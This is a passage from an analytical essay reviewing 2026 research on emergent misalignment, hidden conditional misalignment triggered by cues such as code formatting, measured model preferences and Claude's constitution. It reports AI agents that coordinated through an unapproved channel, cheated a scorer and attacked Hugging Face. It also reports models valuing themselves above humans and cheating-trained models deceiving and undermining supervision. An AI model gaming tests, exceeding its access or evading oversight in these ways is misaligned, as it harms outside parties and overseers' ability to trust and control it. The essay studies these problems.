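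Nadaf tested whether such a character exists in the model before any bad training. He had a model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking it during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared only because the fine-tuning failed to teach the model anything. All the results come from one fairly small model.

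In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the harmful training examples in the model's representations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average.

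Li and colleagues show that the misbehaviour is less consistent than an evil character would suggest. Their account predicts where a model will misbehave better than it explains what the model will do. Closeness to bad advice about cars might explain why a model gives a bad answer to someone who needs money, but not why it suggests a bank robbery rather than, say, a hopeless savings plan. Both accounts could be partly right. People who pick up bad habits in one job, for example, usually show them most in similar jobs.

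*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a third explanation, proposed by Soligo and colleagues, that training finds general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This would fit with the first explanation if a ready-made villainous character were the easiest thing to find.

The experiments offer evidence both for and against the orthogonality thesis. In its favor, they suggest that knowledge does little to keep a model's conduct good, since further training on 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with its original training, can make the model behave badly while leaving its test scores almost unchanged. If a link between capability and good conduct is so easily broken, it would not be enough to make capable systems safe.

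Training models to write insecure code also worsened their honesty, their politics and their concern for users' health, which suggests that a model's values are not separate settings. This pattern is familiar in people. We wouldn't trust a mechanic with our savings if he deliberately gave us bad advice about brakes. The models also became more like villains in stories than like agents with an alien aim such as making paperclips. Training on human writing seems to have given them a range of human characters, good and bad.

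Traits can also improve together. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of correct health advice. Afterward, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

### How deep the change goes

Small differences in method can change the results substantially. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had several AI judges score the same set of answers. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how it treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes, after which 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of 6% after harmful training may therefore be partly due to the oddness of the examples, though oddness is unlikely to explain drops as large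 as GPT-4.1's.

Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. In his model, educational code led to misaligned answers at least as often as insecure code did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the examples were similar in length, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

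Some methods that seem to remove misalignment may only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the figure rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers like the code. Other models still misbehaved when given hints of code, even after training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

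In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-4.1 after training on the educational code. The model behaved well unless a prompt mentioned educational purposes. So the educational code was a less harmless control than it had seemed. The rapid recovery that Wang and colleagues reported may also be incomplete, since their questions contained no cues related to the bad code.

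These results make it hard to say what a model's values are. One could say that GPT-4o has good values except when something in the prompt resembles code, or that it has no settled values and its behavior depends on the prompt. It would be similarly hard to say what the values are of a man who was considerate at home and cruel with his old friends.

### Measuring what models prefer

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no single utility function, because they learned from people who disagree and they answer differently in different contexts. But Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have surprisingly consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between two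 at a time. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever outcome came first.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the value of each outcome as an average with some random variation around it. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² measures how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x is worth 2 on average, y is worth 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of values predicts its choices well across hundreds of outcomes.

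Models' preferences became more coherent as the models got larger. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Mazeika and colleagues also found preferences that disturbed them, including cases in which a model valued itself above human beings.

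Their method measures models' stated preferences, which may not match their behavior. It also forces a choice, so a person who had never thought about parrots or the property rights of AI systems would still have to pick A or B, and might do so consistently without caring about either. Gupta and colleagues warn more generally that a model's answers often follow cues in the prompt and habits from its training instead of stable convictions.

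A model could also give consistent answers because it has learned how a typical person, or a typical AI assistant in fiction, would rank the outcomes. Larger models would presumably do this better, so we would expect the improvement with size whether or not they have values of their own. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test whether the ranking predicts what a model does with real tasks and resources.

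Costa and Vicente give some reason to doubt that such answers are stable. They asked their models to play a hundred different people and answer each question in a morality questionnaire ten times. Training on insecure code made the repeated answers much less consistent, but so did training on secure code, which reduced their measure of consistency by 60% on average. If training on ordinary code can do this, a model's answers about morality may not be very robust, at least when it is playing a part.

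Coherence wouldn't tie capability to good values, since the paperclip agent's preferences are perfectly coherent. If larger models do rank outcomes more consistently, they are becoming more like the agents in Bostrom's argument in that respect, and what they rank highly matters more.

### Agents that went after the scorer

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Within hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get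 the scoring program to accept the cheating.

About 700 of the AI agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had wanted to know how capable the agents were, and hadn't wanted them to attack another company to improve their scores.

This is a much better example of AI systems skilfully pursuing an unintended aim than a chatbot that recommends bank robbery. The agents divided up the work and kept at it for days. They had presumably learned from human writing that breaking into other people's systems is wrong, but most of them did it anyway. Heylighen accepts that a system might take unethical steps towards a goal someone gave it, such as blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job. He expects guardrails to prevent the obvious cases, but they didn't prevent this one.

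The agents' behavior does not show that a high score was their final goal. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, whether the agent solved the problem or used a trick. An agent trained this way might come to value the score for its own sake. It might instead treat the score as part of finishing its task, or have picked up a habit of looking for weaknesses in tests without valuing anything further. All three would produce much the same behavior over one week in July.

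We face the same difficulty with a student who cheats on an exam. She may want the grade or the job it leads to, or she may cheat out of habit. To find out, we could see what she does when the exam doesn't count. Similarly, researchers could tell agents that nobody will record the score, or offer them an honest way to finish that scores slightly less. If the agents pursued the score across many such situations, gave up other things for it, and resisted changes that would make them stop, it would be reasonable to call the score a final goal. Their written messages would be weaker evidence. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

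A by-product of training can still become a final goal, much as animals evolved to want warmth or water for its own sake. The agents' interest in the scorer might be an early stage of such a goal, or it might disappear if the test were better designed.

*Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments that connect such cheating with emergent misalignment, including one in which models learned to exploit flaws in the kind of training companies actually use and then misbehaved more broadly. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that learned to cheat on real programming problems. These models deceived people and undermined supervision more often, but did not become broadly malicious. How much cheating leads to other misbehavior seems to depend on the details of the training.

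### Training a character

Some developers now try to give a model a good character as a whole instead of correcting one habit at a time. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have and plays a large part in Claude's training. "Constitution" here means a text, not a set of needs and attachments like a creature's. The document lists several Claude models among its contributors.

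*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the revision as a move from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think. Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", with the judgment to weigh conflicting values in real situations. This aim is much closer to practical reasonableness than to skill at finding means to given ends. It also resembles Grietzer's proposal for agents that act kindly and honestly whatever else they are doing.

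Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude's judgment alone. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Claude's constitution makes the company's decision-making processes the final authority. The businesses that build products with Claude rank below Anthropic, and the people who use those products rank below the businesses. This is sensible if the training might go wrong, since a model with slightly bad judgment would be safer if it deferred to someone. But a model that deferred readily would be only as good as the people with final authority.

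In *Claude's New Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. The experiments with insecure code offer some support. If training on flawed code does less damage to a model when the user has a good reason to ask for the code, then models learn from the apparent reason for an action as well as from the action. But the damage may only be hidden, as it was in GPT-4.1, and Nadaf found no such benefit in his model's answers.

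Claude has certainly learned the text that describes its values. Willison (2026) recalls in *Claude's new constitution* that in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got one Claude model to recite a long description of its own values that wasn't in its instructions. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The recitation shows that the model could state the values, but it doesn't show that the model acts on them, since people can memorize a creed without living by it. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the ideals in the document.

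The most encouraging evidence for training a character is that traits tend to change together. If a few examples of good medical advice can improve a model's answers about money and politics, a developer may not need to foresee every situation in which the model should behave well. But a flaw in one part of the training could also affect the model's behavior elsewhere, and it could stay hidden until someone mentions a particular topic, such as a fishing trip. Developers therefore need to test the model in settings that resemble the worst of its training as well as in ordinary conversation.
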